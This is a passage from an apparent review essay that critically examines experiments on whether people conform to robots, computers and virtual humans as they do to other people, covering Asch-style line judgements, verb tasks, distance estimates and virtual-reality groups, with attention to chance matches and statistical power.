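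Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, instead kept the information constant and changed its source. Sixty people recruited online played an assistant physician who had to choose between two diseases. In each case they saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses by other clinicians, some human and some AI. Participants learned that the symptom pointed to the right disease 66.7 per cent of the time, as did each clinician. Each piece of evidence therefore favoured one disease by odds of 2 to 1. If two clinicians contradicted the symptom, the combined odds were 2 to 1 in favour of their diagnosis, whether they were human or AI.

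With this set-up, the researchers could calculate how much weight each clinician deserved. They classified influence as informational when participants adjusted the weight they gave a source to match its accuracy, and as normative when they gave extra weight to one of two equally accurate sources. By these definitions, AI clinicians had about as much informational influence as human ones but less normative influence.

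The calculation is more exact than a questionnaire, but its second category, normative influence, is broad. The clinicians were entries in a fictitious medical record, and no colleague would learn that a participant had disagreed. Zhong and colleagues argue that people have internalised social norms and apply them even without an audience. But participants could also have given more weight to humans because they didn't quite believe that the AI was right two times in three. The method would still count this as normative influence, although it is a judgement about evidence. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a preference for human sources than of a response to social pressure.

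### Asking people for their reasons

Masjutin, Laing and Maier (2022), in *Why do we follow robots?*, compared conformity to robots and humans and measured both informational and normative motives. In their online experiment, 103 people each faced a human majority, a robot majority and a mixed majority. Participants conformed least to the robots and most to the mixed group.

| Majority | Conformity | Normative motives predicted conformity? | Informational motives predicted conformity? |
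|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | In between | Yes | No |
| Robots | Lowest | No | Yes |
| Humans and robots | Highest | Yes | Yes |

This pattern fits the idea that people follow machines for information and other people to get along. Masjutin and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier robot studies disagreed. If robots have only informational influence, they should have little effect on tasks where people can see the answer for themselves.

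However, these associations rely on people's own reports of their motives. Masjutin and colleagues varied who was in the majority, but they did not manipulate whether participants felt unsure or wanted approval. Participants may have partly come up with their reasons afterwards. Someone who has just agreed with several robots can easily say that the robots probably knew better, but may not like to say that they wanted the robots' approval. With humans, wanting to fit in is a familiar and acceptable reason. So people's ideas about why one would follow a robot or a person could produce some of the pattern in the table, even if the real causes were similar.

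The "no" entries also need care. A motive can predict conformity significantly in one condition but not in another even when its true effect is similar in both, so establishing a difference requires comparing the two associations directly. The human row is also compatible with people learning from other people. Deutsch and Gerard's participants still made many errors behind partitions, and the judgments of the women assessing grey squares still shifted when they typed their answers.

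People may conform so much to mixed groups of humans and robots because these groups exert both informational and normative influence. The effect could also be purely informational. People may expect humans and robots to make different kinds of mistakes, which would make agreement between them better evidence than agreement among robots alone. We can't tell from the reported motives which explanation is right.

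Researchers can ask people how competent they think the agent is, rather than what their motives are, and see whether the answers predict how far they follow it. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, did this with 75 people in three groups of 25. Each participant saw two dots flash one after the other on a tablet and reproduced the distance between them. They then saw a partner's estimate and could move their own any part of the way towards it. One group believed the partner was another participant, one a humanoid robot called iCub, and one a computer. The same program generated the estimates in every group.

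On average, participants moved 23 per cent of the way towards the human, 26 per cent towards the computer and 35 per cent towards the robot. At the end, they rated their own accuracy and their partner's from 1 to 10. People who rated a robot or computer partner higher relative to themselves had followed it more, but the ratings did not predict influence when the partner was human. Zonca and colleagues infer that people respond to machines according to how competent they seem, while social norms complicate how people respond to each other.

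The finding for machines agrees with Masjutin and colleagues' result, although the method was quite different. The evidence of social pressure from humans is indirect. Participants gave the ratings after 66 trials, so they may have rated a partner as accurate because they had been following it. If people had also felt pressure to agree with the human, one would expect them to have moved further towards the human than towards the machines, but they moved least towards the human. Participants in the robot group also met iCub beforehand, and it greeted them and tracked their faces, whereas those paired with the human never saw their partner.

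Questionnaires about the agent can also miss a third source of influence, the experimenter. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, a study of choices in a game, had people observe a group, an individual or a computer that behaved in an extremely prosocial or antisocial way. In every case, participants' attitudes shifted towards the behaviour they observed. With the computer, though, the shift came mainly from participants who were inclined to obey authority, which suggests they were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Because a robot in a laboratory is also the experimenter's equipment, a participant who agrees with it may be deferring to the person who programmed it.

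Some researchers have looked for signs of pressure other than people's own accounts. In the master's thesis *Asch and AI*, Heim (2020) had people judge clear or ambiguous lines in virtual reality alongside humans or artificial intelligences. The response times suggested that people answer more slowly under normative influence, perhaps because they are torn between what they see and what the group says. But people also hesitate when the evidence for two answers is nearly balanced, so a slow answer doesn't necessarily indicate social pressure.

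### Testing people again without the group

Sherif's solo retests gave good evidence that people had accepted their group's value. Conversely, *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* found that adults who copied unnecessary steps in using a tool stopped doing so outside the experimental setting. The paper treats this as one of several signs that the conformity was normative.

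A retest can mislead in both cases. People may keep an answer they never believed because they want to look consistent, or drop one they once believed, as participants in the word game seem to have done when the robots turned out to be wrong. Even a lasting change may be partly due to the presence of others. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, a study of people who trained on a visual task with a partner, included a control experiment to check what the partner's presence had contributed. People in the control experiment trained alone and received equally accurate feedback.

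The word game ended with its questionnaire, so we can't tell whether anyone came to see the robots' drawing as the better fit. A second experiment with iCub, reported in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), came closer to a retest by telling people that the robot would have no further turns. Participants made the same distance estimates with a robot or a computer, but the partner now also took turns revising its own estimates. In one condition, the partner moved a long way towards the participant's answers.

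When the robot deferred to them like this, participants' first estimates became less accurate and moved further from the robot's, which Zonca and colleagues interpret as a loss of confidence in the robot. Yet in their final answers, which they knew the robot could see, participants gave its estimates as much weight as before. They may have been reluctant to show the robot their doubts, much as people are with each other. The researchers then announced a last block in which the robot would make all of its decisions before participants made theirs. Participants' answers could no longer affect how the robot responded to them, and they reduced the weight they gave its estimates by 3.4 percentage points.

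That drop looks like politeness wearing off, but the weight also fell by 1.6 points in the computer group, and the two drops did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of normative influence from a robot, and it doesn't show that people treated the robot more socially than they treated the computer.

### Making the task more important

Volante's second experiment extended the test of raising the stakes to robots by varying the task's importance. When importance was high, participants tended to conform to robots but not to humans.

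If people followed the robots because the task was important, pressure alone is an unlikely cause, and the result supports the view that people use robots as a source of information. It is harder to explain why the humans had no such effect, since Baron and colleagues had found that people conform more to other people when a difficult task matters. The pattern was also reversed in Volante's first experiment, where participants conformed to humans but not to robots. People who badly want to be right may turn to whichever source they consider more accurate, and for some tasks that could be a machine. Testing that explanation would require asking participants, before they see any answers, how good they expect each kind of partner to be at the task.

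## Robots and humans compared on easy visual judgements

Easy judgements are useful for testing whether robots exert social pressure, because people who can plainly see the answer have little to learn from anyone else. Two research teams, one in New Zealand and one in Britain, tested this by seating some people with humans and others with robots. In both experiments adults followed the humans, but neither team found a reliable effect of the robots. A third team later reported that a single robot could influence adults, although in a rather different group.

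### Four robots or four people

Brandstetter, Rácz and colleagues first reported the New Zealand experiment in a conference paper, *A peer pressure experiment* (2014). Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016), in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*, gave a longer account of what is almost certainly the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They share authors, tasks and conclusions, and their sample sizes match. Katsila (2018), in *Active Peer Pressure in Human-Robot Interaction*, puts the 2014 sample at 60, leaving out the people who did the verb task alone. Leaving out the same group from Beckner and colleagues' 78 participants also gives 60.

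The participants were students and native speakers of New Zealand English. Each sat at the end of a row and answered last, after four actors (23 participants) or four Nao robots (19 participants), which are humanoid and 58 cm tall. Each robot wore its own outfit, sat in one actor's place and spoke with a recording of that actor's voice. Working alone, another 18 people judged the lines and 18 more did the verb task.

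In the line task, participants matched lines projected on a screen two metres away. The researchers had tested 107 comparisons on the people who judged alone. They kept the 15 that caused the most errors, which they called ambiguous, and 15 that at most one person had got wrong. After three warm-up rounds with correct answers, the actors or robots gave the wrong answer in all 30 remaining rounds. Asch's confederates had answered correctly in a third of their rounds.

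In the verb task, five verbs appeared on the screen, and each member of the group read one out and gave its past tense. The actors and robots always added "-ed", even when this produced errors like "runned". Participants never had the same verb as the others in that round, so to conform they had to add "-ed" to a different verb. Half of the verbs had only an irregular past tense, and the other half had two accepted forms, such as "dived" and "dove".

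| Share of "-ed" answers | Alone | With four robots | With four humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs with only an irregular form | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Verbs with two accepted forms | 39% | 43% | 59% |

People sitting with humans gave significantly more "-ed" answers than people who were alone or with robots. The small increases with robots were not statistically significant. Results for the lines were similar, in that humans led people to make errors, but on the clear lines people with robots made errors on 1 per cent of trials, compared with 2 per cent for people alone.

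In the irregular-verb part of the experiment, social pressure is a likely reason for saying "runned", because native speakers already know the past tense of "run". Alternatively, participants may have thought they had misunderstood the instructions and were supposed to add "-ed" to every verb. This would be informational influence about the task rather than about English. Robots would exert less of this influence, since someone who hears a robot say "runned" can easily conclude that its program has a crude grammar rule.

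Beckner and colleagues also checked whether the same people conformed in both tasks. In the human group, people who gave more wrong answers about lines also gave clearly more "-ed" forms. There was almost no such relationship in the robot group. One would expect this pattern if people differ in how readily they conform and the errors made beside robots were mostly ordinary mistakes.

The robots had no significant effect on the ambiguous items either. The 2014 paper reports higher conformity when the answer was unclear, but people who worked alone also gave many more of the "conforming" answers on those items. Compared with working alone, being with humans raised the rate of these answers by 21 percentage points on the irregular verbs and 20 on the verbs with two correct forms, while being with robots raised it by 5 and 4. By this measure, ambiguity did not make either group more influential.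 Beckner and colleagues describe the effect of ambiguity as stronger in the human group, but the coefficient in their regression table is negative, so humans changed the odds less on ambiguous items. A verb with two correct forms is a poor test of uncertainty, because a speaker can be quite sure which form they use.

The experiment does not rule out a fairly large robot effect. For clear items, the regression estimates that humans raised the log-odds of a conforming answer by 3.88 and robots by 0.59 (standard error 0.84). A 95 per cent interval for the robots therefore runs from about −1.1 to 2.2, and its upper end is more than half the estimated human effect.

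### The same three robots with adults and children

Vollmer and colleagues kept closer to Asch's procedure in their British experiment. They used his line lengths, with 12 critical trials and six on which the others answered correctly. Of the 60 adults who took part, 20 were alone, 20 were with three human confederates and 20 were with three Nao robots. Participants in groups always answered last. To make the robots seem like individuals, the experimenters named them Snap, Crackle and Pop and gave them different voices and eye colours. The robots blinked, moved their fingers and sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half after answering. Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots.

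The article reports its main results as regression coefficients, which are hard to picture, so this table gives counts that reproduce the published coefficients, standard errors and percentages.

| Group | Critical answers | Wrong | Wrong and matching the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults alone | 240 | 2 (0.8%) | – |
| Adults with humans | 240 | 35 (14.6%) | 29 (12.1%) |
| Adults with robots | 240 | 6 (2.5%) | Not reported |
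| Children alone | 252 | 34 (13.5%) | – |
| Children with robots | 264 | 65 (24.6%) | 48 (18.2%) |

The human confederates clearly influenced the adults, though much less than groups of three had in Asch's experiments (31.8 per cent errors). Adults made six errors with robots, and adults who judged alone made two. The counts show that the published coefficient for the robots (0.26) compares the robot group with the average of all three groups. It is slightly positive because the human group lowers that average, not because adults judged better with robots than alone.

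Four extra errors could easily be chance. A rough 95 per cent interval for the increase in the error rate runs from just below zero to 4 percentage points, while the increase with humans was about 14 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats each person's 12 answers as if they came from 12 different people. The experiment is good evidence that these robots influenced adults much less than humans did, but weak evidence that they had no influence.

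The children made nearly twice as many errors with the robots as they did alone. General distraction is an unlikely cause, since the children were no less accurate on trials where the robots were right. If anything, they did slightly better on those trials, as expected if they were using the robots' answers.

### What the 74 per cent refers to

In this study, the children gave the robots' wrong answer on about 18 per cent of critical trials. They answered correctly on about 75 per cent, and 48 of their 65 errors (74 per cent) matched the robots' answers. The 74 per cent is the study's best-known number, and some readers have mistaken it for the rate at which children conformed. Bower, for example, wrote in *Science News* that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' inaccurate answers.

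The University of Plymouth and Smithsonian magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests* both described the result correctly and gave the children's scores, 87 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the robots. Bower also exaggerates the adults' conformity, writing that they usually endorsed the human group's wrong answers when they did so on about one critical trial in eight.

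The 18 per cent includes some answers that children would have given anyway. Every trial offered two wrong lines, so if children working alone split their errors evenly between them, about 7 per cent of their answers would have matched the robots' by chance. The robots would then have changed roughly one answer in nine. Errors that did not match the robots' answers were about as common as this even split predicts, so nearly all of the extra errors children made with the robots present matched the robots' answers.

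### Are children more easily pressured?

The title of Vollmer and colleagues' paper, *Children conform, adults resist*, suggests that the two age groups respond differently to pressure, but the children also found the task harder. They erred on 13.5 per cent of critical trials when alone, against 0.8 per cent for adults, so a child had more reason to think that the robots might be right. Informational influence could therefore explain at least part of the difference between the age groups, even if children and adults cared equally little about a robot's approval.

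Vollmer told Bower that children may see a robot as a social character, while adults see a machine. Alan Wagner, an aerospace engineer not involved in the study, gave an informational explanation, telling the Washington Post that people tend to believe machines know more than they do, according to Smithsonian magazine. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots into their school. They argue that this would still count as pressure from the robots, since real robots will usually belong to someone too. That is reasonable if the question is whether robots could mislead children, but it doesn't tell us whether children care what the robots think.

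To help separate these explanations, researchers could make the lines easier for children, until they did as well alone as the adults had, or let some children answer where the robots could not hear them. The study also had no group of children with human confederates, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. It therefore can't show whether children, like adults, conform less to robots than to their peers.

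Four children who followed the robots on every critical trial would account for all 48 matching answers. The published standard errors match those calculated by treating every answer as independent, so they overstate the certainty of the result if a few children gave most of the matching answers.

### Adults who did follow a robot

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, objected that people will more often meet one robot among several humans than a group of only robots. They ran Asch's task with a single robot as a minority member of the group and found that it did elicit conformity in adults. According to Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023), who planned a similar experiment with industrial robots in *Asch Meets HRI*, the robot was another Nao. A more imposing robot therefore can't explain why the result differed from that of Vollmer and colleagues.

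The make-up of the group is a better explanation. An adult who disagreed with Snap, Crackle and Pop disagreed only with robots, whereas Qin and colleagues' participants could not go against the majority that included the robot without also going against people. In a mixed group, a robot that exerts very little pressure by itself could still change someone's answer. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of their answer after hearing the others. In the social-cost model, yielding then lowers their expected payoff from being right by 0.8V, where V is the value of being right. If agreeing with each robot is worth 0.05V, agreeing with three robots is worth only 0.15V, and the person keeps their answer. But if agreeing with the humans in a mixed group is already worth 0.77V, one robot raises the total to 0.82V, and the person yields. This would also fit Masjutin and colleagues' finding that people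 conformed most to mixed groups.

Qin and colleagues also tested the robot as a dissenter, a group member who disagrees with the majority. When the robot gave the right answer, people conformed less to the majority and were more accurate. A human dissenter had a similar but somewhat stronger effect. The robot's effect doesn't require social pressure, since people who doubt their own eyes can treat its answer as supporting evidence. Disagreeing with a group may also be less awkward when the robot has already done so.

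When the robot gave a different wrong answer from the majority's, conformity to the majority fell but accuracy did not rise. Asch's task has only three possible answers, so some people must have switched to the robot's line, unless accuracy rose by too little to detect. This is better evidence that the robot itself had influence, but the rest of the group had already given these people a reason to doubt what they saw.

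Qin and colleagues and Vollmer and colleagues both call conformity on easy visual judgements normative. Vollmer and colleagues define normative conformity by the task, as conformity when the correct answer is clear. Deutsch and Gerard defined it by the person's motive. An easy task doesn't show what the motive was, since some of Asch's participants yielded because they thought they were mistaken.

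A group of robots alone may also influence some adults. In *Investigating Conformity and the Role of Personality in a Visual Decision Task* (2022), Elson, Merino and Derrick had 119 students judge Asch's lines in a simulated video call with seven robots. About 48 per cent made at least one error on the 12 critical trials. Only about 8 per cent would have done so if errors had occurred independently at the 0.7 per cent rate of Asch's solo judges. Elson and colleagues conclude that the students conformed to the robots, though less than Asch's participants did to humans.

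But they had no solo group of their own, and their students judged small images in the corner of a screen, which may have been harder than judging Asch's cards. They also counted every wrong answer as conformity, whether or not it matched the robots'. On average, 61 per cent of the errors came in the first half of the session. People may have stopped trusting the robots as the robots' mistakes mounted, but they may also have been getting used to the display. A group judging the same images without robots would have shown how many errors the robots caused.

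### Why the robots had so little effect on adults

The simplest explanation is that adults lose little by disagreeing with a robot. Beckner and colleagues suggest that people did not think the robots had the kind of mind that could judge them. The robots in Vollmer and colleagues' study never reacted to what the participant said, so nothing in the procedure would have corrected that impression. The human confederates didn't need to react, because people assume that other humans notice disagreement. Katsila's robots did respond, saying "Wrong!" or laughing when a participant disagreed. She found more conformity on very ambiguous lines, which suggests that it matters whether robots appear to notice disagreement, at least when people are unsure.

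Agreeing with a robot may even be embarrassing. In Vollmer and colleagues' experiment, participants answered aloud in front of a human experimenter, the only other person in the room, and risked looking foolish if they repeated a robot's obvious mistake.

Low perceived competence could produce the same results. Smithsonian magazine reported that participants in the British study said afterwards they had assumed the robots were malfunctioning or not advanced enough to answer correctly. The New Zealand robots gave people even more reason to think so, because they were wrong about 30 lines in a row. People still followed the actors, who made the same mistakes, but it is much more natural to assume that a robot is faulty than that four fellow students are.

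Adults would probably have conformed to the robots if they had cared enough about what the robots thought of them, or if they had thought the robots could see far better than they could. The results make both unlikely here. They don't show whether social cost or perceived competence explains the difference in conformity to robots and humans, since people may follow other humans on easy line judgements partly because they trust those humans' eyesight. Vollmer and colleagues note that they did not measure how well participants thought the robots could see.

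Tony Belpaeme, one of Vollmer's co-authors, blamed the robots' appearance, calling them "too small, too toylike" to be influential. Size may well matter, but small robots can still influence people. The same model influenced children in his own study and adults in Qin and colleagues' mixed groups, and adults followed Salomons and colleagues' toy-sized robots when choosing drawings. None of these experiments compared small robots with large ones.

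People may also conform less to robots because they have no relationship with them. Beckner and colleagues' robots only greeted the participant and answered questions, and the researchers suggest that people might accept a robot as a peer if it chatted with them first. But the human actors were also strangers and said just as little, so the missing relationship can explain the difference only if people treat unfamiliar humans, but not unfamiliar robots, as peers from the start. Vollmer and colleagues suggest something similar, citing an older argument that people conform more to those who resemble them.

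These results count against the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which predicts social responses to machines at any age. Vollmer and colleagues propose that adults can inhibit the influence of robots. But their data don't show inhibition, because adults who felt no pressure would have given the same answers.

A small automatic effect also remains possible. If the true error rates were those in the British experiment, 0.8 per cent alone and 2.5 per cent with robots, a study would need about 77 adults in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly four times as many as Vollmer and colleagues had. The study would need even more adults if a few people made most of the errors.

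## What happens when visual judgements become hard

If adults ignore robots on easy lines because they can see the answer, robots should gain influence when the lines are hard to judge. Researchers have made the task harder by showing the lines only briefly or making them nearly equal in length. People give an artificial agent's wrong answer more often on harder lines, but they also make more mistakes on these lines when nobody is influencing them, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with the agents.

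### Lines shown for a second or less

In a 2016 experiment, Hertz and Wiese varied both the difficulty of a line-matching task and the kind of agent participants saw. *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments*, a 2021 doctoral dissertation by Kyrlitsias, describes the method. Participants matched lines, saw the answer of a single agent pictured on the screen, and could then change their own answer. Each participant did this with a human, a robot and a computer. Some participants saw the lines for 1,000 milliseconds, while others had a harder task and saw them for only 400.

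People conformed a little to all three agents, and more when they had seen the lines for only 400 milliseconds. The kind of agent made no significant difference at either level of difficulty. This need not contradict the experiments in which adults followed human actors but not robots, because the human here was one picture on a screen. Even in Asch's experiments, a single opponent in the same room had little effect. If the pictured human exerted almost no social pressure, a robot could easily have as much influence.

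Some of the extra switching at 400 milliseconds may also have occurred because people who barely saw the lines wanted to change their guess, whatever the agent answered. There were three lines to choose from, so when the agent's answer differed from a person's first guess, a random change to one of the other two lines would match the agent's answer half the time.

### Groups of computers

In *Conforming to an Artificial Majority*, Midden, Ham and Baten (2015) used groups of agents. According to Kyrlitsias, participants in their first study did a version of Asch's task with a group of people, a group of virtual humans on computer screens or a group of plain computers. The experimenters attached a webcam to each machine to make it seem able to see the lines. Participants conformed to the people but not to the virtual humans or the computers.

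The second study varied the difficulty of the task and had no human group. The lines stayed in view in the easy version and disappeared after 3.5 seconds in the hard version. In the hard version, participants conformed to both kinds of artificial group about equally.

Later papers describe this result inconsistently. In *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect* (2019), Shiomi and Hagita write in one place that the agents' effect was weaker under high difficulty and in another that it appeared only under high difficulty. The second version is probably right, since it agrees with Kyrlitsias's more detailed account.

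Hiding the lines is a good way to make people rely on a computer, because they forget what a line looked like but may expect a computer with a camera to have stored the image.

Kyrlitsias concludes from these studies that artificial groups on screens can exert only informational influence. This is plausible, since a box with a webcam is an unlikely source of social pressure, and giving the machines a human appearance had no detectable effect. But people who are very unsure have little reason not to agree, so even slight awkwardness about disagreeing could have led some of them to conform. Without a human group for comparison, we also can't tell whether the computers had become as influential as people on the hard lines or were still much less influential.

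### Errors that match by chance

Suppose people working alone choose a wrong line on 40 per cent of hard trials, and each trial has two wrong lines. If they split their errors evenly between the two, 20 per cent of all answers will match the wrong line the robots are programmed to name. If the robots name the more tempting line, and people choose it in three quarters of their errors, 30 per cent will match. An experimenter who only counted matches would then find about as much conformity as in the average Asch experiment, even if the participants had not heard the robots.

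When the lines are easy to judge, people answering alone err on perhaps 1 per cent of trials, so they would rarely match the robots' wrong answer by chance. Apparent conformity could therefore rise from under 1 per cent on the easy task to 30 per cent on the hard one without any influence from the robots. To correct for this, researchers need to test people alone on the same lines, count how often they choose the line the robots would have named, and subtract that rate.

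The problem is serious for the lines Shiomi and Hagita used. In an earlier paper, *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?* (2016), participants sat 1.8 metres from a display and matched lines 50, 100 or 150 mm long. The wrong options differed from the right one by 1 to 3 mm, compared with 19 to 44 mm in Asch's experiment. Six humanoid robots, each 28 cm tall, stood on the desk and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials. A seventh robot asked the questions.

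Each of the 20 participants did the task three times, once alone and twice with robots. In one of the robot sessions, five robots answered in turn before the participant and a sixth answered afterwards. In the other, the synchronised session, all six robots answered in unison and then looked at the participant. The researchers analysed only the results of the 18 people who made at least one error in every session.

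Participants felt more pressure from the synchronised robots, although the average rating was below the middle of the seven-point scale. They also made somewhat more errors with the synchronised robots than alone, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The share of answers that matched the robots' wrong answers did not differ significantly between the two robot sessions.

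The paper concludes that the robots made people err more without making them conform. But a comparison between two robot sessions can't show whether the robots influenced people in both. The researchers could have used the solo session as a baseline by counting how often people working alone chose the lines that the robots named, but they used it only to compare accuracy.

The extra errors may instead have come from distraction, since several participants called the synchronised robots cute and participants enjoyed that session more. Participants who felt more pressure were not reliably less accurate in either robot session.

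In the 2019 experiment, Shiomi and Hagita had 54 people judge similar lines with two, four or six robots. People conformed more to six robots than to two or four, and there was no significant difference between two and four. The last robot always answered after the participant, so people had heard one, three or five robots before answering. Conformity therefore rose significantly only when people heard five robots, whereas in Asch's human groups by far the biggest increase came between one opponent and three.

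Each group had only 18 people, so the exact number is not very reliable. The experiment also had no group that did the task alone. Some errors would have matched the robots' answers by chance, which inflates all three conformity rates, and without a solo group we can't tell whether two or four robots had any influence. Chance matches should have been about equally common with two, four and six robots, so they don't easily explain why six had more effect. However, six robots may have been more distracting, which would have produced more errors and so more chance matches.

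Women conformed more than men in this experiment. They were also less confident in their own answers, and precision weighting predicts that less confident people will rely more on others. The difference could therefore reflect lower confidence rather than greater social pressure, although women did report being more influenced by the robots. The number of robots had no detectable effect on confidence or reported influence.

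### From 8 to 63 per cent in virtual reality

Virtual reality can seat a participant among life-sized virtual humans, which should feel more like Asch's experiment than a row of screens does. Kyrlitsias and Michael-Grigoriou (2018) used this setup in *Asch conformity experiment using immersive virtual reality*, with lines that were easy to tell apart and stayed in view while people answered. In their first experiment, 13 people sat with five virtual humans who were wrong on 8 of 12 trials, and nine people sat alone. The two groups together gave only three wrong answers out of 264.

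The virtual humans may still have affected how quickly people answered. Participants took longer when the group had just switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and less time when it had just switched back. The researchers noticed this pattern in a graph before they tested it, so it needs confirmation in new data. It could also reflect surprise at the group's sudden mistake.

The second experiment had 52 participants and four virtual humans. Four participants (7.69 per cent) followed the group to a wrong answer at least once. This figure understates the group's influence because the 52 include a control group whose virtual companions always answered correctly. There were seven wrong answers in all, and the article reports an average of 0.28 for each person who heard the group make mistakes. That implies about 25 such people, so the four who conformed were about 16 per cent of them.

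More than half of the seven wrong answers came the second and third times the group was wrong, and none came the last three times. Kyrlitsias's dissertation describes a similar decline in an experiment by Rayburn-Reeves and colleagues in the online world Second Life. Participants knew that real people controlled the other characters, yet they followed the group's first mistake and not its second. People seem to lose trust in a group that keeps making visible mistakes, whether or not it is human.

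Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues (2020) then made the task harder in *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments*, and 24 of 38 participants (63.16 per cent) conformed. The researchers suggest that difficulty was one reason for the increase, but they also changed several other things.

| | Second experiment of 2018 | Experiment of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Display of the lines | In view while people answered | Five seconds |
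| Wrong answers from the virtual humans | 8 of 12 trials | 6 of 18 trials |
| People who heard wrong answers | About 25 of 52 | All 38 |
| Introductions | None | Everyone gave a name, age and occupation |

The researchers introduced everyone by name to make participants feel less anonymous, which could have increased normative influence. The virtual humans were also more credible in the later experiment because they were right on two thirds of the trials instead of one third, and this could have increased informational influence. The researchers also mention a better headset, but both articles list an Oculus Rift and the same model of graphics card.

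Counting people instead of answers exaggerates the increase further. In the 2020 experiment, each participant judged six sets of lines twice, once after the virtual humans had answered correctly and once after they had answered wrongly. Presumably the 24 people who "conformed" were those who made more errors when the group was wrong. But if everyone had a 20 per cent chance of erring on each trial and ignored the group, about 35 per cent would still make more errors when the group was wrong, purely by chance. If the lines were so easy that nobody erred, the figure would be zero.

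The virtual humans did influence people in 2020, however. Participants made on average 1.47 more errors, out of a possible six, when the group was wrong than when it was right. The lines were the same both times, so difficulty can't explain the difference. But correct answers from the group probably helped people, so the difference doesn't measure only the harm done by wrong ones. For example, if someone errs on 20 per cent of trials alone, 10 per cent with a correct group and 30 per cent with a wrong one, being misled accounts for only half of the 20-point difference.

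The experiment also tested whether eye contact adds social pressure. For about half of the participants, the virtual humans turned to look at whoever was answering, and for the others they stared straight ahead. People who received eye contact had a stronger sense of being together with others and were less confident in their answers. They did not conform significantly more. They made 1.5 more errors when the group was wrong than when it was right, compared with about 1.44 for the others, if the article's overall average is correct. (The article itself gives 1 for this second group, which does not fit that average.)

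Kyrlitsias and colleagues think eye contact made no difference because the influence was informational, so people cared whether the virtual humans were reliable rather than whether they seemed human. This is plausible, but with groups of 18 and 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of eye contact.

### Ambiguity measured by entropy

Showing lines more briefly makes a task harder, but it doesn't tell us how hard. Coppolino Perfumi, Cardelli and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity in virtual environments*, measured ambiguity directly, by asking separate groups of people to answer without any influence and calculating the entropy of their answers. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of people who choose each of three options, the entropy is

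−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

With three options and natural logarithms, the Shannon entropy of people's choices is zero when everyone chooses the same option, 0.64 when the shares are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and 1.10 when people divide evenly.

In the main experiment, 181 students believed they were answering online with six others. A program generated the others' answers, and the student always saw five of them before responding. The first task was Asch's line judgement. In the second, students chose which of three adjectives went best with a word, and in the third they matched invented words with real adjectives or real words with invented ones. Students conformed 1.4 per cent of the time on the lines, 15.2 per cent on the real words and 29.8 per cent on the invented ones. The researchers split the items in the two word tasks at the median entropy and report 30.4 per cent conformity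 above it and 7.4 per cent below.

Chance matches could account for much of the apparently strong support these figures give the uncertainty prediction. If people working alone divide evenly among three options, a third of them will match the group's answer by chance. A conformity rate of 30 per cent on very ambiguous items is therefore about what we would expect if nobody paid attention to the group. The researchers knew how often people had chosen each option without any influence, so they could have corrected for this, but they reported the uncorrected rates. The tasks also came in a fixed order, from least to most ambiguous, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the group could have contributed.

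The experiment is only indirect evidence about artificial agents, because the students thought that the others were human. Only its easiest task, judging lines, was visual. On that task, students who faced five apparent fellow students conformed hardly more often than Asch's solo judges had erred. So when virtual characters on a screen fail to influence people's judgements of easy lines, the reason may be the screen rather than the characters' being artificial.

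### Estimating a distance with a robot

Zonca and colleagues avoided the problem of chance matches by letting people revise an estimate on a continuous scale. People saw two dots, each flashed for a fifth of a second, and reproduced the distance between them. They could then move their estimate towards that of a human, a computer or the robot iCub. Since they could not move away from the partner's estimate, every revision counted as influence. This may have inflated the results somewhat, but for all three partners.

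The task was hard, and participants missed the true distance by about 20 per cent on average. The partner's estimates, which a program generated, were off by about 10 per cent, so under the weighting formula participants should have moved roughly 80 per cent of the way towards those estimates. They moved much less, partly because they did not realise that the partner was more accurate. In every group, participants on average rated their own accuracy above the partner's.

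Participants followed the robot more than the other partners from the start. The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's data to estimate how far people moved towards their partner at the beginning and end of the 66 trials. The table gives these estimates.

| Partner | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| Computer | 24.3% | 28.1% |
| Human | 21.0% | 24.7% |

Zonca and colleagues attribute the early difference to prior beliefs. At the start, participants had seen few or none of their partner's estimates, so they had to rely on what they expected of a robot, a computer or a person. They may have expected a robot with cameras and precise movements to judge distances well. In a meeting before the experiment, iCub had turned towards an identical tablet and pointed at it as if ready to begin. Since only the robot group met its partner, some of the difference may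 also have come from familiarity or liking.

The gap in influence between the robot and the human narrowed from 14.6 to 9 percentage points, mainly because people came to trust the human and the computer more. The robot's influence fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. The researchers think participants relied less on their expectations as they saw more of their partner's estimates. Participants never learned the correct distance, so they could judge the partner only by how closely its estimates agreed with their own.

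The two groups also responded differently to early disagreement. When the partner's first estimate was far from their own, participants in the robot group later gave their partner about 16 points more weight than those in the human group did. When the first disagreement was smaller, the groups did not differ significantly. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people blamed themselves when they disagreed with the robot but blamed the partner when it was human. This finding is tentative because each subgroup had only about a dozen people.

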